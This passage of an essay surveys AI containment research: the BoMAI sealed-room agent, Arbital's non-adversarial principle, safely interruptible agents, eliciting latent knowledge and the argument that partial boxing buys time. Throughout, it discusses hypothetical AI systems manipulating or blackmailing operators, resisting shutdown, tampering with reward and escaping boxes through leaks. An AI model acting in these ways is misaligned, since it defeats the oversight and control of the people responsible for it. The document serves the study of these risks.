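Alfonseca and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion than their title suggests. They claim to have found a limit on using one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk at all. They say nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they admit that computability theory can't answer that question.

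Yampolskiy thinks the burden of proof should lie with those who say AI can be controlled. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before spending resources on it, and he wrote in 2020 that nobody had done this for the control of AI. He also quotes Yudkowsky's counterargument that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every method anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it.

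### A sealed room with the questioner inside

Cohen and colleagues describe an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that could be a limited counterexample. It learns by reinforcement, meaning it takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and works out which actions bring more reward.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), an extended version of the work, explains the danger using AIXI, the ideal agent that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued about. Suppose a person rewards AIXI by pressing keys on a computer. AIXI will probably learn that its reward depends on the keys. If it could find a way to take control of the computer and permanently keep everyone else away, it would, because nothing else would bring as much reward.

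BoMAI's designers try to remove any incentive for it to take over the world. They put the computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI displays some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each session, called an episode, has a time limit. If the operator presses the button to open the door early, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero for every remaining step. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. Its text can affect the outside world only after all the rewards for that episode are settled, so taking over the world would gain it nothing.

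BoMAI's box differs from an ordinary one mainly in that the operator who reads the AI's messages is also inside, and so can do nothing in the outside world until the episode is over. For this to work, the room must let no information out. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into a vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's risk much smaller than a coal miner's.

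They think sound travelling through the room's solid support would be the hardest leak to prevent. They also consider whether someone could signal by blocking neutrinos, but a person blocks only about one every few years. They estimate that a nation or large company could easily afford the room.

An agent that explores by trying everything may try something disastrous, so for some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses BoMAI's actions. BoMAI calls the mentor with a probability proportional to how much it expects to learn from the episode, up to a maximum of 1. Since BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum. If the probability in episode i were 1/i, for example, BoMAI would call the mentor about 7 times in the first thousand episodes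 and 14 times in the first million. They also prove that BoMAI's expected reward in each episode will eventually be at least as high as the mentor's, or short of it by an arbitrarily small amount.

### Two explanations of the same reward

The room removes BoMAI's reason to influence the outside world, but BoMAI must also believe that it has no such reason. BoMAI learns a world-model, a program that predicts the observation and reward that will follow each action. At the start of each episode, it picks the world-model it considers most probable and plans with it.

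BoMAI might learn a world-model in which its reward is the number the operator types, or one in which its reward is whatever number ends up in a particular memory cell of the computer. The two make identical predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the cell. But an agent that believes the second could have a reason to trick the operator into leaving the room and starting a process that changes the cell. Further ordinary experience won't distinguish the two, so the designers must make BoMAI favour the harmless one from the start.

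They do this by penalising memory. Each world-model has unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of cells, ℓ, during an episode. Before seeing any evidence, BoMAI gives each world-model a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where the designers choose β between 0 and 1. With β = ½, a world-model that needs 20 extra cells starts out about a million times less likely.

A harmless world-model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and catch up on events afterwards. A dangerous one must follow the effects of BoMAI's actions on the outside world during the episode, since it predicts that they will change the reward. That should take extra memory. Cohen and colleagues call a world-model "benign" if the reward it predicts for an episode doesn't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. Their main safety result is

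lim (β → 0) P[ ∃ i₀ ∀ i > i₀ : ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is benign ] = 1

Here ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is the world-model to which BoMAI assigns the highest probability at the start of episode i. The formula means that BoMAI will probably reach some episode i₀ after which it always plans with a benign world-model. The designers can make this as close to certain as they like by choosing a small enough β.

The proof has three parts. BoMAI's predictions about the actions it actually takes eventually become accurate. If β is small enough, BoMAI will probably also stop using world-models that need more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues then assume that every accurate world-model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. So once BoMAI's world-model is accurate and needs no more memory than the true one, that model must be benign.

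### Whether the assumptions hold

The argument depends mostly on that last assumption, about memory. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in a public leaderboard of AI agents that had learned simulated tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. For each of ten tasks, they found the smallest neural network that performed above the median. Tasks with more complicated states generally needed bigger networks, with hidden layers ranging from 8 units to 1,600.

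This is weak evidence, as they admit. It compares unrelated tasks, while the assumption is about adding the outside world to a model that already includes the room. It also shows only a trend, with an exception, since the simplest task used 20 units and the next simplest used 8. Even one exception among the world-models could matter, because BoMAI might choose that one.

An exception seems plausible. The true world-model has to predict what would follow from any action, but a rival only has to be accurate about the actions BoMAI takes. The rival might save memory by leaving out whatever else could happen in the room, and use some of that memory to model the outside world.

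Another assumption is that the true world is among the world-models BoMAI considers. In practice, BoMAI would need to simulate the entire world alongside a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call the design "wildly intractable" and compare it to minimax, the exhaustive game-search method that preceded programs like AlphaZero. They hope that, with proper analysis, designers can transfer BoMAI's safety features to practical systems. But BoMAI maximises its reward for the current episode by definition. Training a neural network on such a reward may produce a system with a different aim, as Hubinger pointed out about oracles.

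The proof also doesn't rule out manipulation of the operator. In 2019 Cohen offered prizes for criticism of an early version, and Wei Dai asked what would happen if an operator described some symptoms and asked whether to seek emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, we should expect BoMAI to say no, because an operator who leaves for the hospital will end the episode and its rewards. Cohen agreed that BoMAI aims for answers that sound right to the operator. He also changed his description of the agent from "benign" to "unambitious" after Wei Dai objected to the first word.

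Cohen argued that people could fix such problems by trial and error, since a deceptive answer would not be an existential catastrophe. For example, the laboratory could add a second person who watches the operator and can set the reward to zero. Another commenter replied that an easily manipulated operator makes the setup safer, because BoMAI can get the maximum reward without attempting anything worse. If the staff make the operator harder to fool, they give BoMAI more reason to look for a flaw in the room. Cohen answered that this matters only if the room has a flaw. He was right about the theorem, but laboratories have often been wrong about whether their boxes were secure.

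Wei Dai also worried that BoMAI might win over its operator with persuasive but harmful ideas, which the operator would later spread. BoMAI would gain nothing from their spread, and Cohen thought an unintended side effect was unlikely to be catastrophic.

Cohen and colleagues worried more about blackmail. BoMAI could threaten to harm the outside world unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving. This is a good answer if the operator knows which of his later actions would carry out the threat, but he may not know after spending hours talking to something much cleverer than he is.

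### How long "eventually" might take

The theorem guarantees that i₀ exists but gives no figure for it. The theorem would still hold if BoMAI became safe only after a billion hour-long episodes, which would take about 114,000 years. Cohen and colleagues say that they "can only offer informal claims" about the episodes before i₀. They argue that BoMAI will quickly learn that opening the door stops its rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrates this, and that it will learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

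That order of learning is plausible, and the mentor gives the staff some control over it. But people would have to live through the period before i₀, and the argument about that period is not part of the proof.

Christiano raised a sharper version of this objection during the exchange over the early draft, pointing out that a theorem about the long run can be true for an unsatisfying reason. Suppose BoMAI's world-model wrongly predicts that tampering with the computer will earn reward. If BoMAI tries it and gets none, that world-model loses credibility, so BoMAI can make such mistakes only a limited number of times. An agent that caused a disaster in episode 50 and learned from it would count as safe from episode 51.

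Cohen replied that he had designed the proof to avoid this by making dangerous world-models unlikely from the start, so that BoMAI would never need to test them. Christiano was not convinced that this worked, since things other than the computer's memory could cause similar problems. The published theorem doesn't settle the disagreement, because it places no limits on what happens before i₀.

Christiano also found a fault in the early version, which penalised world-models for being slow instead of for using memory. A world-model could avoid the penalty by storing a table of answers worked out in advance. He calculated that the penalty would begin to matter only after a number of episodes comparable to a busy-beaver number for programs a trillion bits long, long after BoMAI had become extremely capable. Cohen accepted the criticism and changed the weighting, and the published version penalises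 memory use.

Under the new penalty, a smaller β makes it more likely that BoMAI will eventually be safe, but it may also prolong the period before the guarantee applies. Suppose the true world-model requires a million more memory cells than a crude rival. With β = ½, the true model starts out 2^1,000,000 times less likely than the rival, so BoMAI needs about a million bits of evidence in its favour before preferring it. With β = ¼, BoMAI needs about two million.

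### How the two results fit together

A perfect harm-checker must judge every possible program, including ones written to defeat it. The BoMAI result concerns a single program that its designers fully specified, so they didn't need a general method for predicting what programs do. The halting problem doesn't stop engineers from proving things about particular programs, which they do all the time.

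However, the halting problem also affects BoMAI. Its world-models can be any programs, with unlimited memory between episodes, and no procedure can tell in every case whether such a program will ever produce its next prediction. To calculate its beliefs exactly, BoMAI would need the kind of procedure that Turing and Church ruled out. The proof that it becomes safe therefore applies to a machine that nobody can build exactly, and any real version would have to approximate it.

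Neither theorem describes the situation of a laboratory with a large neural network. The laboratory doesn't need a checker that is right about all programs, and it can't run an agent that considers all possible worlds. The impossibility result still suggests asking for answers in a form that the staff can check, and rejecting any that fail. BoMAI suggests settling an AI's reward before its answers can affect the outside world. The laboratory couldn't prove that either precaution would work, because it would not know what its training had produced.

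The bound in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* addresses that gap more directly because it concerns what training produces. It also doesn't depend on waiting for an unknown episode i₀, but nobody has yet measured the quantities it depends on.

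## Whether safety work should start from an AI that wants to escape

An ordinary box is a precaution against an AI that wants to escape. The counterfactual oracle and BoMAI are attempts to give the AI no reason to escape. Some critics of thinking about how to trap AI want all safety work to start from the AI's motives in this way. They believe the worst mistake a laboratory can make is to build an AI that it has to hold back.

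### Hoping that a search finds nothing

The standard statement of this view is the *Non-adversarial principle* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI safety. Under this proposed design rule, people and the AI they build should never come into conflict, and nobody should build a computation that searches for ways to hurt us and then try to stop it.

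Suppose a laboratory doesn't want its AI to use the internet yet, so it keeps the computers offline. If the AI works by searching for strategies that serve its goal, and the internet would help, it will also search for ways to get online. The laboratory is then relying on that search to fail, so the staff have to block every route, including ones even less obvious than Bostrom's radio waves.

The alternative is an AI that never searches for a way to escape, and so would stay offline even if somebody plugged in the network cable. Arbital compares a confined AI that wants to escape to a toaster with a heating element and a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast. Even if the AI finds no way out, the laboratory has used computing power on a search that it wanted to fail.

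A related test is to imagine the AI suddenly becoming all-knowing and all-powerful. If this would end in disaster, only the AI's weakness is protecting people. *AI safety mindset* (2017) compares such an AI to a space probe whose software would crash if the other seven planets lined up. That almost certainly won't happen during the mission, but NASA would fix the software anyway. The test is severe, and a kind, sensible person might well fail it without needing to be locked up.

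The principle is easier to apply to a program that people write by hand than to a neural network. Arbital argues that everything inside the computer follows from code that people chose to run, so they are responsible for any search that harms them. People are also responsible for what a neural network does, but they didn't write its searches and may not know which ones it runs, so the advice not to build a hostile search is hard to follow.

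### Where opposition still has a place

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes three ways to keep an AI from misusing the internet. A directed AI can have full access, because it wants to do good and understands well enough which actions would cause harm. If an internet connection suddenly appears, a limited AI does nothing with it, because its programmers haven't yet approved the internet as something for it to think about. Opposing an AI means assuming it would do harm if it could, and trying to stop it by disconnecting it from the internet and putting its processors in a metal cage.

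Directing is a form of motivation selection, and opposing is what people usually mean by boxing. A program that can think only about chess is an example of limiting. But walls alone don't show which method a laboratory is using. BoMAI's room looks more like a prison than any of the other designs do, yet if it works, it follows the non-adversarial principle, because its walls are there mainly to remove a motive.

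The principle also allows ordinary barriers. Arbital recommends disconnecting an AI under development from the internet, however safe its design seems. The designers should work as if the AI will get internet access next Tuesday, and add the barrier afterwards. If the AI then tries to escape, they should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions was wrong.

This makes the practical disagreement smaller than it seems. Turchin's layered plan also starts with the AI's own design, and a follower of the principle might build the same box he would. The main difference from a laboratory that relies on its box would be the response when the box stops an escape. The laboratory might count this as a success and carry on, whereas the principle implies that the AI's design has failed and the work should stop.

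It follows that the AI should tolerate its safety measures. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (2017), Yudkowsky recommends asking how to keep each proposed measure from setting the AI against its programmers. He says someone who wants an off switch should first ask how to build an AI that doesn't mind people pressing it, and someone who wants a box should ask how to build an AI that cares only about things inside it before planning 15 metres of concrete.

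An AI that wants the safety measures to work, rather than just tolerating them, could notice a broken off switch and report it. But it might also replace the switch with its own idea of a better one, or build a superintelligence outside the box to keep itself inside. Yudkowsky therefore suggests aiming for tolerance first, especially as many safety measures matter only after something else has gone wrong. Tolerance isn't enough for an AI that rewrites its own code, since it would probably leave out a safety feature it didn't care about.

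It is hard to make an AI even tolerate being shut down. Suppose its task is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if someone shuts it down. If the programmers make it want to have an off switch, it will want the switch to stay unpressed. If they make it want the switch to be pressed whenever people choose to press it, it will try to influence that choice. If they make it want to shut down once somebody has pressed the switch, it may first build a second machine to fetch the coffee. They could try to keep the AI from ever thinking about the switch, but a good general model of the world will probably include it.

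Arbital calls putting the principle into practice "a major open problem". The laboratory that wanted a sealed room because it didn't understand its machine's goals can't solve the problem by adopting the principle. If the laboratory can neither direct nor limit the machine, it can either oppose the machine or not run it, and the principle is mainly an argument for not running it.

### Assuming the worst as a research method

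Defenders of trap-thinking can reply that imagining a hostile AI is different from building one. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an online post, distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst, including one borrowed from cryptography. A cryptographer designing a private messaging method assumes that a spy reads every message. She doesn't believe this is usually true, but a method that works against a spy will also work when there is no spy. Similarly, a researcher can ask what a hostile AI would do to a design without expecting the AI to be hostile.

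The assumption can also simplify the problem. A reader of the post observed that the worst case is often far easier to think about than realistic cases, since a researcher doesn't have to estimate how often each failure will happen.

People who use this method propose a design, try to break it, and keep what they learn. *AI safety mindset* gives an example from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its observations would do science and make art. Scientific laws do compress data, because a short formula can replace a long table. But the AI could get far more reward by encrypting an endless string of zeros, so that it looks random, and then revealing the key, which makes the whole string compressible to almost nothing. This failure shows that designers should look for whatever would score highest on a goal, instead of listing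 good activities that would score fairly well.

The Alignment Research Center turned this habit into an explicit procedure. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many plans, predicts what a camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans would look good only because they fool the camera. The AI's prediction model must in some sense contain this information, since it predicted the footage correctly. The researchers want to train an addition to the model, called a reporter, that answers honestly when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

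Their procedure is a game between a builder and a breaker, which one researcher can play alone. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a case where the training might fail. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder can object that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that training would produce the good reporter after all. If the objection succeeds, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder needs a new proposal.

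Suppose the builder proposes training the reporter on scenes so simple that people are sure of the answers. A good reporter would translate the prediction model's information about a scene into human terms. The breaker describes a bad reporter that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers on every training scene, so training might produce either. Only the good one would reveal a theft that people couldn't see.

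The builder might then have one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and supply the true answers for training. If the vault's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could find, the operator might use number 9 while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observer would then answer wrongly, so training would penalize it. The breaker responds with a reporter that uses only human knowledge but checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter passes the training but still misses a theft that depends on physics no human understands.

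Next, the builder has AI assistants teach people more science so they can label harder scenes. The breaker points out that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science, so the prediction model could still contain knowledge that nobody had time to learn. If people instead adopt the best predictive model, it may have nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and they won't know how to label the scenes.

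Christiano and colleagues require the breaker to present a specific case in which the model understood the question, gave a clearly wrong answer, and knew better. The case doesn't have to be likely, which is the main weakness of their approach. A training method that would work on every network anyone ever builds could be rejected because of one contrived example. They accept this weakness because they fear that methods that work on human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find new ones. They also say simple methods could still play a part in practice.

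They kept from these rounds the distinction between reporting what is true and reporting what people would believe. A reporter can learn to do the second even if no AI wants to escape, because training it on human answers can reward it for repeating human mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues start by imagining failure, but they agree with Arbital about what to build. One response to the vault problem is to install more cameras that watch each other. They think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat the cameras and because they consider it needlessly dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. The non-adversarial principle is a rule about which searches to run, so a research method can imagine the prohibited searches without breaking it.

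### A trap baited with reward

A smaller example comes from a 2022 forum thread for half-formed safety ideas, where a contributor suggested using "wireheading" as a safety device. An AI wireheads when it gets an enormous reward from a trivial act that has little to do with its purpose. Researchers usually treat this as a fault, but the contributor proposed offering the AI a huge reward for something harmless that only a very capable AI could do.

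The suggested task was to carve a childish insult into Mount Everest in letters ten metres high. An AI with no power over the physical world couldn't do this, but one with advanced nanotechnology could do it easily and would have no reason to do anything more harmful. Another contributor imagined a software version, in which the AI's reward record is left where a clever enough AI could alter it. The AI would give itself infinite reward, change its clock so that infinite time seemed to have passed, and do nothing more.

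The contributor who proposed the trap saw two problems with it. The AI might kill people so that they couldn't keep it from the prize. It might also find the prize so attractive that it spent all its time on hopeless attempts to win it.

The size of the prize is hard to set, as an invented example shows. Suppose the AI earns 1 unit of reward for a day's ordinary work and could earn a billion by seizing power. To be more tempting than seizing power, the prize must be larger, say 2 billion. But then a day spent trying for the prize with a one in a billion chance of success is worth 2 units, so even a weak AI would stop working. With a prize of 1,000 units, a weak AI would keep working until its daily chance of success rose above one in 1,000. But once the AI could seize power, it would find that far more attractive than the prize.

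Others in the thread pointed out that winning the prize might not make the AI safe. If its reward lasts only as long as the writing does, it has a reason to remove anyone who might erase the writing. One of them suggested rewarding the AI for carving the words and then shutting down, instead of for the existence of the words. To prevent the distraction, the designers could have the AI ignore the prize until it was easy to win, and always expect to go on ignoring it. The person who suggested this didn't know how to ensure that the AI would have that expectation. Without it, the AI would avoid the trap, since falling into it would ruin its current plans.

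Given these objections, the trap mostly fails. Repairing it requires an AI that values an act more than a lasting result and has a particular false belief about its own future. Designers who could control an AI's motives and beliefs that precisely would hardly need the trap. The distinction between rewarding an act and rewarding a state of the world that the AI will want to protect still holds, as a point about goals. But people already knew it in other forms, such as the episodic reward for oracles, so the exercise seems better as training for its participants than as a source of discoveries.

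### An off switch that a robot doesn't learn to avoid

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with a warehouse robot that has no goal of escaping but learns to avoid being shut down. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, the staff shut the robot down outdoors and carry it in to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. Going out for a box is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside.

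Armstrong had earlier proposed compensating an AI for each interruption, an idea related to making it indifferent to changes in its goals. Orseau and Armstrong instead temporarily override the robot's behaviour, so that it seems to have chosen to stop. They call a learning method safely interruptible if the robot still ends up behaving as well as it would if there were no further interruptions.

Whether a method has this property can depend on one term in its formula. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value of each action in each situation. After an action that brings reward r, each moves its estimate towards a target:

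Q-learning: r + γ · (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ · (value of the next action actually taken)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a simplified robot does one job and stops. Going outside earns nothing, carrying in a box is then worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 however often the staff intervene, because carrying in the box is still the best next action. If they intervene half the time, Sarsa's average target is 0.45. Staying indoors is worth 0.6, so only the Q-learning robot goes out.

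Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions and that Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it updates its estimates with the action it would have chosen itself, instead of the one the staff imposed. The staff can't override the robot every time while it is learning, or it may never explore enough to find the best behaviour, but they can override it more and more reliably over time.

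Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether every learning method could easily be given the property, and named policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly, as a doubtful case. They did prove a weaker version for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, and presented this result as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

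Yudkowsky argues in *Interruptibility* (2017) that this leaves the harder problem unsolved. The method changes what an agent learns from past interruptions, so it doesn't help with an AI that foresees its first one and realises that stopping would keep it from its goal. An AI that could edit its own code would also have no reason to keep the part that makes it interruptible. These objections are consistent with the theorems, which concern agents that learn as if interruptions were no part of their task, but they mean that such agents are easier to deal with than the ones people worry about.

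Even so, this is the best example here of containment work producing a result that is useful elsewhere. Orseau and Armstrong drew on earlier worries about machines that resist correction, and their result is useful to anyone who has to stop a robot while it is learning. The study of self-confirming predictions is another by-product that matters well outside containment. But a robotics engineer could have noticed the warehouse problem without imagining a hostile AI, so thinking about how to trap one at most helped people find the problem sooner.

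### Whether computer security is the right model

The habit of looking for ways a design could fail comes largely from computer security, where designers expect intelligent attackers. Besides adding protection, security experts try to rely on fewer assumptions. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* gives the example of an ordinarily cautious programmer who hides a file of passwords in a specially protected part of the disk. An expert worries about assuming that nobody can read the file, and looks for a design that doesn't need that assumption. The standard solution is to store a scrambled version of each password, which lets the computer check a password without keeping a readable copy.

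By this standard, an AI that doesn't want to go online is more secure than one behind a strong barrier, because its designers need to make fewer assumptions. *AI safety mindset* reaches the same conclusion by comparing attackers. A good system can make attacks harder for a rival government, but against a superintelligence, "The winning move is not to play," because people probably can't have adequate security, or couldn't know that they had it.

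In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) disputes the comparison between computer security and AI training. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. Pope argues that nothing in the training process adapts this way to defeat a method that produces an AI with decent values 99% of the time. He grants that users attack chat models with cleverly written messages, but says the model isn't attacking itself. He adds that nobody would raise a child by trying to make its goals withstand every possible attack. Any person would behave badly under enough pain or exhaustion, and good people mostly try to avoid such situations.

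Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, and he shares Yudkowsky's aim of not creating one. They disagree about how hard that is. A commenter replied to Pope that training isn't hostile, but it searches for any network that scores well, and most ways of scoring would produce a network with the wrong aims. The commenter concluded that designers need to think like security experts when they choose what to reward, and wondered whether some current methods work only because the AI isn't thinking about them.

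*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates checking the plans of an already misaligned AI from choosing a training method, two problems that this dispute tends to mix. Blocking most of a misaligned AI's harmful strategies achieves little, because the AI will look for one that isn't blocked. In choosing a training method, the existence of a few dangerous networks matters much less than how common they are among the networks training might find, because training isn't a search for dangerous networks.

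This supports Pope on training and counts against treating every counterexample in the builder-and-breaker game as a prediction. But his 99% figure is less comforting if many laboratories train AI systems. With a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at least one hostile AI is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If one such AI could do irreparable harm, the method isn't good enough by itself, though it would still be much better than one that failed half the time.

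Security thinking therefore fits the finished AI better than it fits training. But a laboratory can't treat the two as separate stages, because a network can acquire goals partway through training, and the staff can't tell from its good behaviour when that has happened.

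## The case that partial containment buys time

A laboratory that can't tell what its training has produced may still benefit from containment it doesn't fully trust. The modest case for containment requires it to hold only until researchers find a better solution, or until a limited AI has done enough useful work to improve the situation. Anything that makes escape somewhat harder should make containment last longer, and the extra time is useful if someone uses it well.

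On this view, boxing is a temporary support, like the scaffold that holds up a stone arch until the last stone is in place. It has to hold until several pieces of research, such as methods for reading a network's inner workings, are ready to be used together, because none would be enough alone. Boxing can be useful even if it would eventually fail, but there is little point in it if nobody is doing that research.

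An invented example shows how much a modest improvement in containment might help. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each month of finding a way to make the AI safe without the box. Their chance of finding it in time is 46% if the box holds for 12 months and 56% if it holds for 16, even though the box eventually fails in both cases. If the monthly chance is only 0.5%, the same four extra months add about two percentage points. The example assumes that a late failure is no worse than an early one, which some critics of containment deny.

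### A plan for a boxed oracle

*An AI-in-a-box success model*, an online post, proposes a plan based on this argument. Like Armstrong, its author thinks a safe oracle may be easier to build than an AI that is safe without confinement, and so might be ready before someone else's unsafe AI. The staff would combine familiar precautions, such as a shielded room, short answers and frequent resets, with training that makes the oracle myopic, so that it pursues only its reward for the current question.

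The staff would make the long-term plan for saving the world themselves, divide it into steps, and ask this oracle only technical questions whose answers they could test quickly and without doing anything irreversible. They would reward the oracle after the test. For example, they might ask for a program that predicts short-term share prices. The author, who has a background in high-frequency trading, notes that such a program could make 1,000 trades in a day. If 550 of them are profitable, luck is a poor explanation, because a program with an even chance of winning each trade would do that well on fewer than one day in a thousand.

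In the post's example, the profits pay for an intelligence agency, with ten times the budget of America's National Security Agency, to find out who is building advanced AI. The laboratory then has to make those people stop. The author calls this plan "lame" and offers it only as an illustration. The oracle helps with every step except the last, which is the only one that would protect anybody, and a private company that spied on the world's AI researchers would itself be dangerous. The division of labour, in which people choose the aims and the oracle supplies parts they can test, is more convincing than the plan.

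The author would also like a different kind of oracle that isn't friendly but would much rather its operators stay in power than another AI take over. This would give it a reason to offer good strategic advice. It might also manipulate the staff when it had little to lose, so the staff would keep its answers short and ask the myopic oracle to look for faults in them. The author doesn't know what goal would produce this preference. One reader thought a myopic oracle promising, especially for speeding up alignment research, but knew of no way to verify that an AI was myopic.

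### What another layer is worth

Adding a layer to a box is another modest improvement. If three independent layers each miss 10% of escape attempts, an attempt gets through all of them with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. An escape becomes more likely than not after nearly 700 attempts, compared with seven for a single layer.

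If there is also a 5% chance that a hidden fault disables all three layers, such as a flaw in software they all rely on, the overall risk rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.095, or about 14%. The table extends the calculation to more layers and to a rarer fault.

| Independent layers | Risk over 100 attempts, no shared fault | With a 5% chance of a shared fault | With a 1% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
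| 3 | 9.5% | 14.0% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% |

A fourth layer is well worth adding even if the layers might share a fault. After that, the staff would do better to look for the shared fault than to add a fifth layer, which would help very little.

The table also assumes that the staff let the AI make all 100 attempts. If each layer has an alarm of the kind Babcock and colleagues recommended, and the layers share no fault, the first attempt has a 99.9% chance of setting off at least one alarm. A box that would probably fail within a thousand attempts may therefore still be quite good at giving the staff one warning.

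Leading laboratories have not always had more than one safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's tests of hacking ability had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, when they needed several.

### How long a better box lasts

How much time a restriction buys depends on how fast AI is improving. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that the length of task AI could complete was doubling roughly every four months. Suppose that capability in general doubles at this rate, and that a box can hold an AI up to eight times as capable as today's. Eight times is three doublings, so the box lasts a year. A box that can hold an AI sixteen times as capable as today's lasts four months longer. In general, a box that works up to k times today's capability lasts 4 × log₂(k) months,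 so each additional four months requires a box that can hold an AI twice as capable.

This is only an illustration, because task length doesn't measure the ability to escape. An AI might become much better at long programming jobs without becoming more persuasive, or it might learn one new skill that suddenly makes the box useless. Nobody knows how to determine whether a box could hold an AI eight times as capable as today's.

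The calculation does show why a small improvement might matter more than it seems to. If today's AI is too weak to help much with safety research, and becomes useful only at four times its present capability, it won't be useful for the first eight months of the box's year. The original box then allows four months of useful work, while the better one, which lasts only a third longer, allows eight.

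Progress may also speed up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported on 30 November 2026 that METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the change. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the box that lasted a year would last six months. An AI that does AI research inside its box can therefore shorten the time the box lasts.

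### Who else gets the time

In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* on Cold Takes, Karnofsky writes that a limited AI that could do a great deal of safety research could probably also do a great deal of research on making AI more powerful. Relying on such an AI for safety research therefore works only if the leading developers put safety first until they can make the more powerful systems safe. He is much more hopeful if AI projects move cautiously than if they race.

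Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors.

Competitors also limit how much time containment buys. If a laboratory's box lasts a year, but a rival with no box is three months behind, the world gets about three months before an AI of the same capability is running without restrictions. Making the first laboratory's box last longer wouldn't change that. Leads are often about this short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese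 models.

Containment also uses up some of a laboratory's lead over its rivals. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. If a laboratory had a fixed amount of computing power, monitored everything, and made progress in proportion to the work its models did, it would get about 83% (1/1.2) as much done as an identical rival that monitored nothing. After a year it would be two months behind. Real progress also depends on many other things, but a two-month delay would use up much of a lead of a few months.

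The usual reply is that rivals can agree to share the burden. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI called for common standards on 30 November, citing the competitive disadvantage of its September pause. Such standards would let developers be careful without losing ground. OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Such an agreement would make the argument for buying time much stronger, but other leading developers had yet to accept it.

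Another reply is to contain AI where it could do damage, as well as where people build it. A country could keep the controls of its power stations and weapons off the internet and require several people to approve any dangerous action. These precautions would work against a rival's AI, a stolen one, or an obedient one in the hands of a criminal, none of which a box in the laboratory would stop. But a country has many things to protect, including its water, its food and every laboratory that handles dangerous germs. People have already defeated some of these barriers, as when the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian machines that were not connected to the internet. An AI that invented a new kind of weapon could also bypass defences designed for the old ones. Protecting the most important sites is a sensible use of the time that boxes provide, but even that would probably take years, which is more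 time than one box is likely to provide.

### Work that people can't check

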